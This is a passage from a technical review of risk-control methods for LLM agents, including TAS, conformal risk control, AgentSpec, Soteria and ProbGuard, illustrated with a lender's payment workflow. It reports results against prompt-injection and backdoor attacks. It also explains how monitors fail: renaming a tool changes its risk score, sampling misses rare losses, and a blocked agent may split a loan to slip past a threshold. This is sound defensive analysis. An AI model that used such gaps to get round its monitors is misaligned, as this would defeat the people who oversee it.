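For comparison, they used the 2025 method to choose a fixed threshold from the first 1,000 samples. That threshold kept CVaR well below 0.1 throughout, even as the replies became more toxic, but it discarded many more replies than necessary. The experiment therefore shows that the online method wastes less of the model's output, not that it is safer. It also measured the worst 15% of rounds, a much broader tail than a one-in-a-thousand disaster would require.

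### Judging a whole run

A threshold on the final output can miss trouble further back. If the agent has copied a false income from a forged payslip, its letter approving the loan may still be polite, accurate about the terms and consistent with the customer's record. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, split the failures that a system lets through into two parts:

P(accepted and failed) = P(accepted, and the final answer is visibly wrong) + P(accepted, and the answer looks fine, but an earlier step failed).

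A check that sees only the final answer can limit the first part while the second grows.

They solve this by calibrating on complete runs. Each step gets a risk score S between 0 and 1, and the score for the run is 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)…, which is high if any step looks risky. The system then uses conformal risk control to choose a threshold for this combined score. Steps within a run may depend on each other in any way, because only the runs have to be exchangeable.

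In a test built from a public set of reading questions, Opoku and Banahene aimed to accept failed runs at most 8% of the time, then made the relevant passages harder to find. A threshold based on the final answer accepted failures in 31.7% of runs. Calibrating on whole runs reduced this to almost zero, but increased the share of runs in which the system stepped in from 45% to 69%. If the lender's reviewer had to look at 69% of applications, the agent would save little work.

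They also estimated how much their guarantee weakens when conditions change. In one test, the median allowance for drift was 0.675, against a target of 0.08 for accepted failures. The system accepted failures in only 0.3% of runs, so it worked well, but the guarantee had become nearly worthless. The method also limits only the average rate of failure, not tail risk, so a run that loses $10,000 can count the same as one that loses $1 million.

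### How TAS shares a budget between steps

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies a tail measure across a whole workflow. Its method, TAS, estimates the tail risk of each step before the agent takes it and compares the estimate with what is left of a risk budget shared by all the steps in the workflow.

TAS treats the workflow as a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and the chosen action. In TAS, the state consists of the user's request, everything that has happened since, and the total cost so far. The estimate for a payment can therefore account for a suspicious document that the agent read five steps earlier.

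The cost of a step comes partly from rules. TAS first assigns the step a risk level, mostly from words in the name and arguments of the tool. Words such as "send", "transfer" and "delete" raise the level, and words such as "search" and "read" lower it. It then adjusts the cost for other features:

| Feature of the step | Effect on the cost |
|---|---|
| Risk level | Starts at 0.5 (low), 2 (medium), 6 (high) or 12 (critical) |
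| Type of operation | × 0.8 for reading, 1.3 for writing, 1.8 for sending, 2.2 for anything irreversible |
| Recipient outside the organisation | × 1.8 |
| Personal data or passwords | × up to 2.5 |
| High-risk words in the tool's name | + up to 2 |

A language model, GPT-5 mini, also rates the step, and TAS combines its rating with the rule-based cost.

An agent can carry out a proposed action in different ways, so TAS samples n possible outputs and computes the cost of each. It sorts the costs from lowest to highest and takes a weighted average of those from position αn upwards. The weight at position k is proportional to e^(k/n), which makes this a spectral risk measure. Pan and colleagues use n = 200 and α = 0.95, so the average covers the 11 highest costs. The largest weight is about 5% greater than the smallest, so the result is very close to a sample CVaR.

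The budget starts at 20. TAS compares the estimate with the remaining amount, and there are three possible outcomes:

- If the estimate is lower, the agent takes the step.
- If the two are exactly equal, the agent takes the step and the workflow then stops.
- If the estimate is higher, TAS rejects the step, returns to the state before it, rules out that action and lets the agent propose another. After several failed attempts, for example three, it gives a fixed safe reply and ends the workflow.

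After each step, TAS subtracts the cost that actually occurred, so an early risky step leaves less room for later ones. With a fixed threshold for each step, an agent could take fifty moderately risky steps in a row without exceeding it.

### The results

Pan and colleagues tested TAS with four main models (Llama3-70B, Qwen2-72B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2) on three benchmarks. Agent Security Bench includes direct prompt injection, where the attacker's instructions are in the user's request, and indirect injection, where they are in material the agent reads while working. It also includes a backdoor attack, which relies on a hidden trigger. AgentDojo tests agents on office-style tasks with injected instructions, and Agent-SafetyBench scores how safely an agent behaves.

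| Test | Measure | No defence | TAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection, four-model average | Attack success | 76.89% | 45.15% |
| Indirect injection, four-model average | Attack success | 48.60% | 29.73% |
| Backdoor, four-model average | Attack success | 85.19% | 35.19% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | Attack success | 47.51% | 3.93% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.2 | Attack success | 6.78% | 1.36% |
| Agent-SafetyBench, four-model average | Safety score | 0.404 | 0.664 |

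The agents didn't become less useful. On Agent Security Bench, average performance without an attack was 63.63% with TAS and 61.81% without it.

AgentDojo provides the best evidence for TAS. A rival defence called Sentinel reduced attack success for GPT-4o to 4.96%, almost as low as TAS, but the agent completed only 10.19% of its tasks, compared with 63.32% with TAS. The AgentDojo results for the two open models are uninformative, because attacks almost never succeeded even without a defence, and the models completed only about a tenth of their tasks.

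Some of the percentages in the text don't match the tables. Pan and colleagues claim average safety improvements of 47.95% against direct injection and 70.25% against indirect injection, but the averages above give reductions of 41.3% and 38.8%. The first claim is correct if the average includes two smaller models from the appendices, Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B. Across all six models, the success of direct attacks falls from 69.13% to 35.98%. The same calculation for indirect attacks gives a reduction of 42.6%, so the 70.25% remains unexplained. The text also understates TAS's gain on Agent-SafetyBench, giving 61.36% when the scores in the table give 64.3%.

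The appendices also report false positive and false negative rates. These don't measure how accurate the risk scores are, although they are supposed to show that TAS assesses risk reliably. For GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the false positive rate of 36.68% is the share of tasks that the agent failed to complete, and the false negative rate of 3.93% is the rate of successful attacks. By this definition, an agent with no defence has a false positive rate of 43.26%, even though it never flags anything.

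A more useful check was to corrupt 10% of the scores at random. Attack success rose only from 45.15% to 45.61%, though performance without an attack fell from 63.63% to 59.37%. But random errors are an easy test because many cancel out over 200 samples. A scorer that consistently underrates one kind of step would be a bigger problem.

Pan and colleagues then removed parts of TAS one at a time. These are the average rates of attack success over the four main models:

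| Version | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAS | 45.15% | 29.73% |
| Without the Markov decision process | 57.24% | 37.75% |
| Without the spectral weights | 62.50% | 38.69% |
| One sample instead of 200 | 75.46% | 45.31% |
| Average cost instead of tail cost | 78.94% | 46.75% |
| Without the budget | 85.50% | 55.00% |
| No defence at all | 76.89% | 48.60% |

Every part of TAS seems to help, and the budget helps most. Without its budget, TAS has no limit to enforce, so it should perform about as well as no defence. The results are identical for Llama3-70B, but for GPT-4o, direct attacks succeed 73.25% of the time without the budget and 55.50% with no defence. That gap of almost 18 points is larger than the 15 points GPT-4o gains from the full version of TAS. Something else must have differed between the two set-ups.

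The effect of removing the spectral weights is also larger than the change in weights should produce. If the reduced version differed only in giving the 11 highest costs equal weight, its estimates would be within 2.5% of the full version's. Yet with the reduced version, direct attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 67.50% of the time instead of 40.35%, and performance without an attack fell from 79.50% to 63.75%. The two versions probably differ in more than their weights, so this result is weak evidence for choosing a spectral measure over plain CVaR.

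More fundamentally, the benchmarks don't test tail risk. An attack that succeeds 45% of the time is a common event, and the benchmarks count successes without measuring how much harm each one does. Pan and colleagues plot the distribution of costs and find fewer very high costs with TAS. But they measured those costs with the same scorer that TAS uses to reject steps, so they would see this pattern even if its scores had little to do with real harm.

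They also chose the budget of 20 and α = 0.95 by testing values against direct injection on the four main models. The direct-injection results may therefore be somewhat better than TAS would achieve against attacks not used to tune it.

### Does the budget keep tail risk under its limit?

Pan and colleagues aim to keep the tail risk of the whole workflow within the budget, but they don't prove that TAS does this, and it can fail to do so even in simple cases.

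Suppose the agent has 6 left in its budget and proposes a step that costs 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. The step's CVaR at α = 0.95 is (0.01 × 100)/0.05 = 20, so TAS should reject it. But TAS estimates CVaR from samples, and with n = 20 there is an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) that none of them includes the outcome that costs 100. The estimate is then zero and the agent takes the step.

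With n = 200, as in the experiments, TAS misses the costly outcome 13% of the time. If the agent answers each rejection with an equally risky alternative, up to three times, the chance that TAS accepts one of the four steps is 44%. Rarer losses are harder to catch. If the step costs 1,000 with probability 0.001, its CVaR is still 20, but 200 samples miss the costly outcome 82% of the time.

More samples would help, but TAS with n = 200 already uses 2.34 times as much computation as an undefended agent, mostly because of the sampling. A conformal method would deal with the same uncertainty by adding a margin, which TAS lacks, for losses that might be missing from the data. The $50,000 that the lender added to its past losses was such a margin.

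The budget can also fail to limit a workflow's total risk even when every estimate is perfect. Suppose a workflow has ten steps, and each causes a loss of 380 with probability 0.0025 and otherwise no loss. Each step has a CVaR of 19, just within the budget of 20. TAS subtracts only losses that have already occurred, so the budget stays at 20 and every step passes until a loss occurs. The chance of a loss somewhere in the run is about 2.5%, which gives the whole run a CVaR of about 188, more than nine times the budget.

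One remedy would be to subtract each step's estimated tail loss from the budget, whether or not the loss occurs. In this example, the first step would use 19 of the 20, and TAS would reject the second. But the agent would then run out of budget on long jobs even when nothing had gone wrong.

Sampling has another limitation that increasing n cannot fix. The 200 samples show how the agent's output varies from the same starting point. In Tuesday's theft, any sensible output would have led to the same payment. What was uncertain was whether the payslip was genuine, and resampling the agent does not vary that.

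### A budget with a guarantee

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, show what is needed to prove that a system stays within a shared risk budget. Their system sends each question to a cheap language model first. It accepts the answer if the model's confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes the question to a more expensive model. The system accepts at most one model's answer to each question, so the risk of accepting a wrong answer is exactly the sum of each model's contribution. If the system accepts a model's answers to 10 out of 100 questions and two are wrong, that model contributes 2% to the risk, although 20% of its accepted answers are wrong.

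Sun and colleagues divide the total budget between the models and choose thresholds on one set of data. They use a second set to pick the best arrangement, and fresh data to check each model against its share of the budget. The system goes into use only if every model passes, and otherwise a fallback takes its place. They prove that this procedure keeps the expected rate of accepted errors within the total budget. If a model fails its check, the developers also know where the problem is.

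The main comparison used a risk budget of 45%, so the guarantee allowed the system to accept wrong answers to nearly half of all questions. The guarantee limits average risk rather than tail risk, and it excludes questions on which every model falls short of its threshold, even though the system still answers them.

The lender couldn't copy this arrangement directly, because its stages all handle the same application instead of taking turns. A forged payslip passes through the agent, the checker and the payment tool, and the loss depends on all three together. The lender could still use fresh data by running TAS on several thousand held-out applications and measuring the remaining losses before trusting a budget of 20.

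### Where the costs come from

TAS measures risk in points on its own scale, and a budget of 20 points doesn't correspond to any amount of money. The designers chose the keywords and multipliers by hand, without a hazard analysis to show which steps can lead to a loss. The rules have trouble with all three of the lender's failure paths. The table shows the rule-based costs before the language model adjusts them, assuming that the lender has named its tools "update_record", "send_email" and "release_funds":

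| Control action | Cost when harmless | Harmful case | Cost when harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter an income in the customer records | 2.6 | The payslip is forged | 2.6 |
| Email a file to a customer | At least 38.9 | The file belongs to another customer | At least 38.9 |
| Release funds | 4.4 | A required review is still open | 4.4 |

The harmful and harmless versions get the same score because the rules don't cover the circumstances that make the action unsafe. Any email to a customer scores more than the entire budget because the customer is outside the organisation. A payment's score depends on what the programmer named the tool. If the lender renamed "release_funds" to "transfer_payment", the score would rise from 4.4 to at least 26.4, even though the tool would do the same thing.

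The language model could correct some of this. Pan and colleagues say that it takes the workflow's context into account, so it might account for an open review if it received that information. But the prompt template in their appendix has fields only for the tool's name, its arguments, the features that the rules extract, and, optionally, the rules' own risk level and the attacker's goal. A real lender wouldn't know an attacker's goal, so if the experiments supplied it, scoring was easier than it would be in practice.

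STPA would give the lender better conditions to score, such as whether a required review is still open when the agent releases funds. The lender knows roughly how much it could lose on such a payment, so it could assign a high cost if the review is open and a low one if it is closed. For a condition this clear, it could instead use a rule to block the payment.

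## Turning hazards into enforced rules and state models

Checking a rule against paying during an open review gives a yes-or-no answer before each payment and requires no estimate of risk. If the payment tool enforces the rule, the agent can't complete the late-review path. Someone still has to work out which rules the lender needs and write them precisely enough for a program to check.

### Deriving a rule

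In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) derive rules with an adapted form of STPA. Their example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. Its three tools list events, change an event and send an email. The user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting, but its email to the user's colleagues mentions the treatment.

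The derivation has five steps:

1. List the people the agent affects, here the user and the other people at the meeting.
2. List what they value. The user values privacy, and the others value prompt news of changes.
3. Invert each value to get a loss, such as a leak of private information.
4. Look for behaviour that could cause the loss, such as putting private details in an email.
5. Decide which losses matter enough to prevent, and write requirements for them.

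This produces two requirements. Emails about a change must include only essential details and nothing private without the user's permission, and the agent must promptly notify everyone else at the meeting. A program can't check words like "private" and "promptly", so Doshi and colleagues replace them with conditions on data and tool calls. They treat every detail of an event as private from people who aren't attending it, and forbid emailing those details to them. They also require one email to every attendee right after each change. The others at the meeting aren't attending the treatment, so the first condition keeps it out of the email without a model having to judge whether it is sensitive.

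This analysis is lighter than the one in Leveson and Thomas's handbook because it omits the control structure and the search through the four types of unsafe control action. That may be enough for three tools, but by drawing the control structure, the lender's analyst could notice that the agent gets no feedback about reviews.

For the late-review path, the lender already has the requirement that no funds may leave while a required review is open. The checkable version is:

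for every payment p on a flagged application, there is an approval a such that

a ≺ p, a.application = p.application, and a.amount = p.amount,

where a ≺ p means that the approval came first. Without the second condition, the reviewer's approval of one customer could release another customer's money. Without the third, the agent could pay out more than the reviewer approved. The approvals must also come from a record that the agent can't edit. On Tuesday at 16:30 the record contained no approval, so the payment tool would have refused to pay.

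A rule about data would help with the wrong-recipient path. If a customer's file may go only to the address in that customer's own record, confusing two people with the same name no longer sends bank statements to a stranger. But neither rule affects the false-record path. Even if the lender required every income in its records to come from an uploaded payslip, a forged payslip would meet that requirement.

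Doshi and colleagues propose that a program outside the agent enforce such rules by checking each tool call before it runs. It would block some calls, require others, allow safe ones without asking, and ask the user about the rest. They limit the questions because people who get too many stop paying attention. The program needs labels that show which data is private and what each tool can do. They would make these labels compulsory in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. If a tool's supplier labels a private file as public, the program will let it through.

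Doshi and colleagues have so far tested the idea only in Alloy, which searches a logical model for sequences of steps that break a rule. Alloy quickly found a sequence that leaked private data into an email when the model had no rules. Once the rules were added, it found no violations, and the agent could still reschedule events and notify people. The result is a yes-or-no guarantee about a simplified model, and it covers only sequences up to a fixed length. They have not yet built the program that would intercept real calls.

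### AgentSpec and Soteria

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, built a working system for enforcing rules on agents. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check and the action to take. The lender's rule would look like this:

```
rule @hold_payment
trigger release_funds
check
    review_required
    !review_approved
enforce
    stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Instead of stopping the agent, a rule can refer the step to a person, trigger some other fixed action, or have a language model reconsider the step. The last option removes the guarantee, because the model may still let the step proceed.

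In tests, AgentSpec's rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe code executions and every hazardous action in ten categories of household task. They also kept self-driving cars within the law in every scenario. The checks took milliseconds. But people wrote these rules for dangers they already knew about, and AgentSpec has no step for finding unknown ones.

Language models cannot yet reliably replace those people. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write rules for the household tasks. Of the actions its rules flagged, 95.56% were dangerous, but the rules caught only 70.96% of the dangerous actions. o1 is now an old model, and newer ones may do better. A person should still compare the lender's list of unsafe control actions with the finished rules, because a missing rule produces no error message.

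Soteria (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) also checks the agent's plan before the agent uses any tools. The agent writes the plan as a small program with branches, and a theorem prover checks that each tool gets valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every possible route through it obeys the rules. In one example, an airline lets the agent cancel a reservation only if the customer hasn't flown any of the flights. If the plan looks up the reservation and cancels it without checking for flown flights, the prover rejects the plan and the agent has to repair it.

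The agent may still depart from a verified plan, so a monitor also checks each tool call. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent can return to the plan to find another way to finish. Soteria can also enforce duties, such as reading a file back after writing it. The lender needs a duty too, because an agent that never paid anyone would satisfy a rule that only blocks payments. An approved applicant would then not receive money on the day it was due, which is one of the lender's four hazards.

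He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four language models. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four, completed a task without breaking a rule:

| Tasks | No safeguard | AgentSpec | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline reservations | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail orders | 46.5% | 37.7% | 90.4% |
| Long tasks with files and documents | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

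With Soteria, no model broke a rule on any task. The best result for any rival system was 93% of tasks without a violation. He et al. set up the rival systems themselves, so a team that knew AgentSpec better might have got better results with it.

The perfect score follows from the design, because the monitor blocks any call that would break a rule, and the researchers used the same rules to count violations. They had translated each set of policies into 24 to 41 formulas, with help from a language model and a few hours of checking by hand. While auditing the results, they found and corrected some wrong or missing formulas. Breaking a policy that they never translated could not have counted as a violation.

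Verified plans were much less safe without the monitor. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini followed all the rules 80% of the time without it, and Gemini 3 Flash did so 58% of the time. The guarantee therefore comes from the monitor, while the plan mainly helps the agent finish its work. Planning also made tasks more expensive. An airline task with Opus 4.6 cost $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 with no safeguard.

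### Blocking actions and finishing tasks

The high success rates are Soteria's more important result, because blocking unsafe actions often leaves an agent unable to do its job. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour. In one of these studies, a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that carry out transactions for customers. But in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

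Part of the explanation may be that small chances add up over repeated attempts. If an agent attempts 20 unsafe actions during a task and each has a 6% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.94²⁰, or 71%, assuming the attempts are independent. A blocked agent may well keep trying. If the lender's agent can't release $40,000 without a review, it might split the loan into two of $20,000, which the checker wouldn't flag. To prevent this, the lender would have to apply the $30,000 limit to each applicant's total instead of each loan.

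Another study in the survey, *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), looks more encouraging. Its system acts on estimated probabilities instead of fixed rules, and it cut unsafe actions by household agents by 65.37%. The agents still completed 80.4% as many tasks as they did without it. A stricter version, which halted the agent, cut unsafe behaviour by 93.60% but reduced completed tasks by more.

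The 65% and the 94% shouldn't be compared, because the agents, tasks and definitions of "unsafe" all differed. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of seven of the survey's nine main claims as very low, and note that the 94% result rests on a single study. Soteria's results with Opus 4.6 suggest that the loss of useful work isn't inevitable. The lender should still measure completed safe loans as well as blocked payments.

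### State machines and "100% coverage"

An analyst can also draw the whole workflow as a state machine instead of writing separate rules. A state machine is a list of states, such as "under review", "approved" and "paid", with arrows for the events that move an application from one to another. The lender's original workflow has an arrow from "under review" straight to "paid". Once the lender removes it, a program can check whether any other route reaches "paid" without passing through "approved", which again gives a yes-or-no answer.

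In *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) combined a state machine with STPA and HARA (hazard analysis and risk assessment), the car industry's standard method for rating dangerous situations. They studied a car that can swerve or drift around an obstacle when braking isn't enough. In their main scenario, a truck blocks the road at a T-junction.

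The team used STPA to identify the unsafe control actions: the car doesn't swerve, swerves when nothing is in its way, swerves too late, or stops swerving before it is clear of the truck. The state machine has six states, from normal driving through imminent collision to the response after a crash. In the state machine, if the manoeuvre fails, the car tries to hit the truck as gently as possible. The team generated test scenarios from the unsafe control actions and the transitions between states.

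They ran 1,880 simulations. The main comparison used 1,165 of these, all on a dry road, with varying speeds and times to collision. Emergency braking alone avoided a collision in 45% of them, and the evasive manoeuvres raised this to 81%. Mean impact speed fell from 18.9 km/h with braking to 9.0 km/h with drifting.

These figures aren't the probabilities a driver would face. The 81% is a share of the points on a grid, and every point counts equally, however rarely it occurs in traffic. When the car had at most 0.7 seconds left, no strategy succeeded more than 27% of the time. With more than 1.3 seconds, the evasive manoeuvres always worked. If most real emergencies leave less than 0.7 seconds, the true success rate is far below 81%. The paper's breakdown by time also averages to about 70% instead of 81%, and it is unclear why.

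Arab and colleagues also report 100% coverage of hazards, unsafe control actions and the range of test conditions. They explain that the first two are complete "by construction", because the method generates tests from the lists of hazards and unsafe control actions. This coverage can't show that the lists themselves are complete, and the researchers acknowledge that some hazardous states may be unknown. For example, an analyst who forgot to include the lender's email tool could report 100% coverage without testing any emails.

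The third figure has the same limitation. The tests covered every feasible point on the grid of speeds and times, but the truck always moved at 10 km/h. The simulations also assumed that the car's sensors detected everything correctly, even though the list of dangerous scenarios includes a pedestrian whom the car fails to detect.

The tests were useful in showing that a gentler crash was the best available outcome in only 22 of the 1,165 cases, because the car could usually either avoid the truck completely or do almost nothing. Arab and colleagues correctly say that neither HARA nor STPA alone could have shown this, but a team could have run the same grid of simulations without either method. The hazard analysis contributed a reason to ask whether the gentler crash was possible.

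Gleirscher (2019) points out in *Risk Structures* that a risk model often labels only some states as safe or dangerous. The designer also has to decide how to treat the rest, and can allow them until someone finds a danger or forbid them until someone shows that they are safe. Suppose the lender's reviewer approves a loan and then reopens the file before the agent pays. If nobody has labelled this state, the first policy lets the payment go ahead and the second holds it. Holding the payment is safer for the lender's money, but an honest applicant may have to wait.

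### Estimating the chance of reaching a bad state

A state machine with a probability for each transition can be used to calculate the chance that an application in its current state will end in a loss. ProbGuard, first released as Pro2Guard, does this for agents. An expert chooses a set of true-or-false conditions, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and each combination of true and false values is a state. ProbGuard then estimates the probabilities by counting how often the agent moved from one state to another in past runs. In one example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of those cases, so the estimated probability is 31/184, or 16.85%.

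The result is a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. While the agent works, ProbGuard calculates the probability that it will stay safe and steps in if this falls below a threshold. In driving tests, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold that produced no false alarms. The threshold turns the probability into a yes-or-no decision but, unlike a rule, deliberately allows some risk.

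Suppose the lender has records of 1,000 applications from before it fitted a payment lock, 200 of them flagged. (The figures are illustrative.) The agent paid 150 of the flagged applicants before the review ended, and three of those turned out to be forgers. For a flagged application with an open review, the chance of a loss is

150/200 × 3/150 = 1.5%.

If the lender steps in whenever the chance of loss is above 1%, it will catch these cases. But suppose the expert left out the condition "a review is open", and the other 800 applications caused no losses. The model would then treat all 1,000 alike and estimate a 0.3% chance of loss for each, so the lender would never step in. STPA can help because it records each unsafe control action with the context that makes it unsafe, and those contexts are natural choices for the conditions to track. ProbGuard's developers instead took their conditions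 from existing collections of traffic laws and household safety rules.

Counting runs into trouble when something has never happened. If the lender has refused 40 applications and the agent has never paid one afterwards, the estimated probability is zero, which is probably too low. ProbGuard therefore adds a small constant c to the count for every transition that the expert considers possible:

P(i → j) = (nᵢⱼ + c)/(nᵢ + c × kᵢ),

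where nᵢⱼ is the number of moves from state i to state j, nᵢ is the number of all moves from i, and kᵢ is the number of possible next states. If a refused application can be closed, reopened or paid, then k is 3. With c = 1, the chance of payment is 1/43, or 2.3%. With c = 0.1, it is 0.25%. For a $40,000 loan, the expected loss is $930 in the first case and $99 in the second, and the only difference is the constant somebody chose.

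The expert can also declare the transition impossible, which sets its probability to zero. This is reasonable if the payment tool physically can't pay on a refused application. But if the tool can pay and is only supposed not to, the lender's model leaves out the risk that it will.

Even a good estimate from ProbGuard gives only the probability of reaching an unsafe state, not how much the lender would lose there. A theft of $10,000 and a leak that costs $1 million could have the same probability. The lender would need to assign a loss to each state before it could calculate a CVaR.

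### Bayesian networks built from loss scenarios

Unlike a state machine, which shows what happens next, a Bayesian network shows how causes combine. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) describes a Bayesian network as a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows are dependencies. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Analysts can fill in these tables from data, expert judgement or both.

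Researchers on autonomous ships have been combining these networks with STPA for several years. *Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships* builds the network from the results of an STPA. *Supervisory Risk Control of Autonomous Surface Ships* (2022) connects such a network to the ship's control system, so the risk estimate changes with conditions at sea and influences what the ship does. Chaal, Bahootoroody and colleagues (2022) use the two methods to select safeguards in *Towards system-theoretic risk assessment for future ships*. *Integrating Software FMEA and STPA* (2023), by another team, adds an analysis of software failures because traditional risk models concentrate on hardware.

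Here is a small network for the lender's payment lock, again with illustrative figures. An STPA might find that staff override the lock when they are busy, and that busy staff also miss the alarm for early payments. Suppose one day in five is busy:

| | Busy day | Quiet day | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff override the lock for a forged application | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| Staff miss the alarm | 80% | 30% | 40% |
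| Both | 24% | 1.5% | 6% |

The true figure is 6%, not the 4% that multiplying the two overall rates would give (10% × 40%), because both safeguards tend to fail on the same days. Paté-Cornell says qualitative ratings overlook this kind of dependency. The network also lets the lender update its estimate each morning. On a busy day, the chance of an override is 30% instead of 10%.

The lender can count busy days, but it may have no record of how often busy staff override the lock for a forged application. An expert would have to guess that rate, and in the table the guess would look the same as a rate based on a thousand cases.

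A range shows the uncertainty better than a single estimate. If the expert thinks the rate on busy days is between 10% and 60%, the overall rate is between 6% and 16%. With three forged applications a year at $40,000 each, and ignoring the alarm, the expected annual loss is between $7,200 and $19,200. A detector that catches two out of three forgeries would save between $4,800 and $12,800 a year. If it costs $20,000 a year, it isn't worth buying anywhere in that range, so the lender doesn't need a better estimate. If it costs $10,000 a year, the decision depends on where in the range the rate falls, so the lender should start recording overrides.

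The number of probabilities analysts have to guess can grow quickly. A node with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table with 1,024 rows, and STPA can easily produce ten causes for one unsafe control action. Analysts have to group causes or assume a simple rule for how they combine. They also have to deal with the feedback loops that make up an STPA control structure, because a Bayesian network can't contain loops.

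In *Risk-Informed Path Planning*, Gezer, Kaya and colleagues (2026) present a network that helps a ship choose a route into a harbour. They model it on a diagram of causes and consequences and don't claim to have derived it from STPA. They are unusually clear that its probabilities are degrees of belief, not counted frequencies. The estimates cover only the events the analyst chooses to include. Gezer and colleagues also acknowledge that the network doesn't express how uncertain its tables are.

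For each point on a possible route, the network estimates how likely a collision or a grounding is to cause each level of harm. The planner gives each level a weight and averages them to get a score for each event. It combines the two scores with the formula that Opoku and Banahene use for the steps of a run, so scores of 0.2 and 0.1 give 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The formula treats the two events as independent, even though they share causes in the network. The planner rejects a stretch of route if the combined score exceeds a limit at any point it checks, even if the average for the rest of the stretch is low.

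The score at each point is still an average over possible outcomes, so a small chance of sinking can get the same score as a larger chance of a dent. Gezer and colleagues mention CVaR as a more detailed alternative but use the average because it is simpler to calculate. The network already provides a probability for each level of harm, so an analyst who could assign a numerical loss to each level could calculate a CVaR.

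## Scoring residual risk along a failure path

Neither AgentSpec's rules nor ProbGuard's probabilities show how much harm a failure would cause. Karim and colleagues want a number that covers both likelihood and harm, and that an analyst can calculate for one failure path at a time. Their framework consists of CPSAINT, a vocabulary for describing a path, and FRIESA-K, a formula for scoring its residual risk.

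### Describing a path with CPSAINT

CPSAINT divides any system into seven layers. The last column applies them to the lender:

| Layer | What it covers | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| P (physical state) | Machinery and other hardware the task depends on | The computers that run the workflow |
| S (sensors) | Signals and incoming data, including software interfaces | The page where applicants upload documents |
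| D (data) | Stored information and the model's inputs | The income in the customer records |
| C (compute) | Planning and decision logic | The agent's language model and the policy checker |
| A (actuators) | Actions that change something outside the program | The payment tool and the mail tool |
| E (environment) | Outside parties, human oversight and regulation | The applicant, the forger and the reviewer |
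| T (time) | Timing and synchronisation | The order of review and payment |

A layer can fail in five ways: corruption, delay, omission, replay (an old message or command takes effect again) and coupling abuse, which presumably means misuse of the link between two parts. Each step on a path pairs one of the seven layers with one of these failure modes, so there are 35 possible steps and about 1.5 million possible four-step sequences.

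Most of those sequences make no sense, so the analyst also specifies which layers can affect which others in the system. A path is valid if each pair of consecutive steps follows one of these connections. But the connections are only between layers, so if bad data can affect the computation, a missing record followed by a replayed computation is just as valid as a false record followed by a wrong decision. The analyst still has to judge whether one failure would cause the next.

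She also has to find the path. Tuesday's theft could be written as

π = [(D, corruption), (C, corruption), (T, delay), (A, coupling abuse)],

for a forged payslip, a mistaken approval, a review that comes after the payment, and a payment tool that acts without it. To write the last two steps, the analyst must already know that the payment doesn't wait for the review. STPA would lead her to ask about this, because mistimed control actions are one of its four types. The five failure modes are less helpful, since they include delay but have no entry for acting too early. Karim and colleagues hope that software will eventually extract paths from a system's design documents, but for now somebody has to do it by hand.

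The environment layer, E, also doesn't distinguish an attacker from a tired employee, because it contains both the forger and the reviewer. The list has only seven layers because it is meant to suit a warehouse, a hospital and a bank. Analysts may subdivide a layer where they need more detail, as the lender would need to.

### The factors in FRIESA-K

FRIESA-K gives each path the score

risk = F × Rᵢ × E × S × A / K.

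Confusingly, E, S and A are now factors instead of layers. They have these meanings:

| Factor | Meaning | On the late-review path |
|---|---|---|
| F | How often something starts the path | The number of forged applications |
| Rᵢ | Reachability: how exposed the path is | The share of forged applications that the agent can pay during a review |
| E | Exploitability: how feasible the attack is once it can reach the path | The chance that a forgery gets past the agent and the checker |
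| S | Severity of the final consequence | The $40,000 that goes to the forger |
| A | Amplification: how much the harm spreads on the way | Other loans approved on the same false income |
| K | How well the safeguards work | The effect of the payment lock |

To stop analysts from counting the same thing twice, Karim and colleagues put anything that makes an attack more likely or its consequences worse in the numerator, and anything that makes an attack harder or recovery faster in K. For the same reason, S includes only the harm at the end of the path. The corrupted record and the mistaken approval therefore don't add to the severity of Tuesday's theft, although any wider damage they do goes in A.

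Most of the originality is in K. Risk managers often give a safeguard an informal score, and Karim and colleagues want to derive its strength from a model instead. They define

K = P₀ / P₁,

where P₀ is the probability of catastrophe within a chosen time horizon without the safeguards, and P₁ is the probability with them. On the late-review path, a forgery that passes the checker always leads to a loss if there is no lock, so P₀ is 1. If staff override the lock for one forgery in ten, P₁ is 0.1 and K is 10. If they override it for half of them, K falls to 2. Gregorian and Yoo's scale would give the lock 3 points in both cases, so this is a real improvement. A K below 1 would also expose a safeguard that made catastrophe more likely.

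K is specific to each path. The payment lock has a K of 1 on the wrong-recipient path because that path has no payment for the lock to stop.

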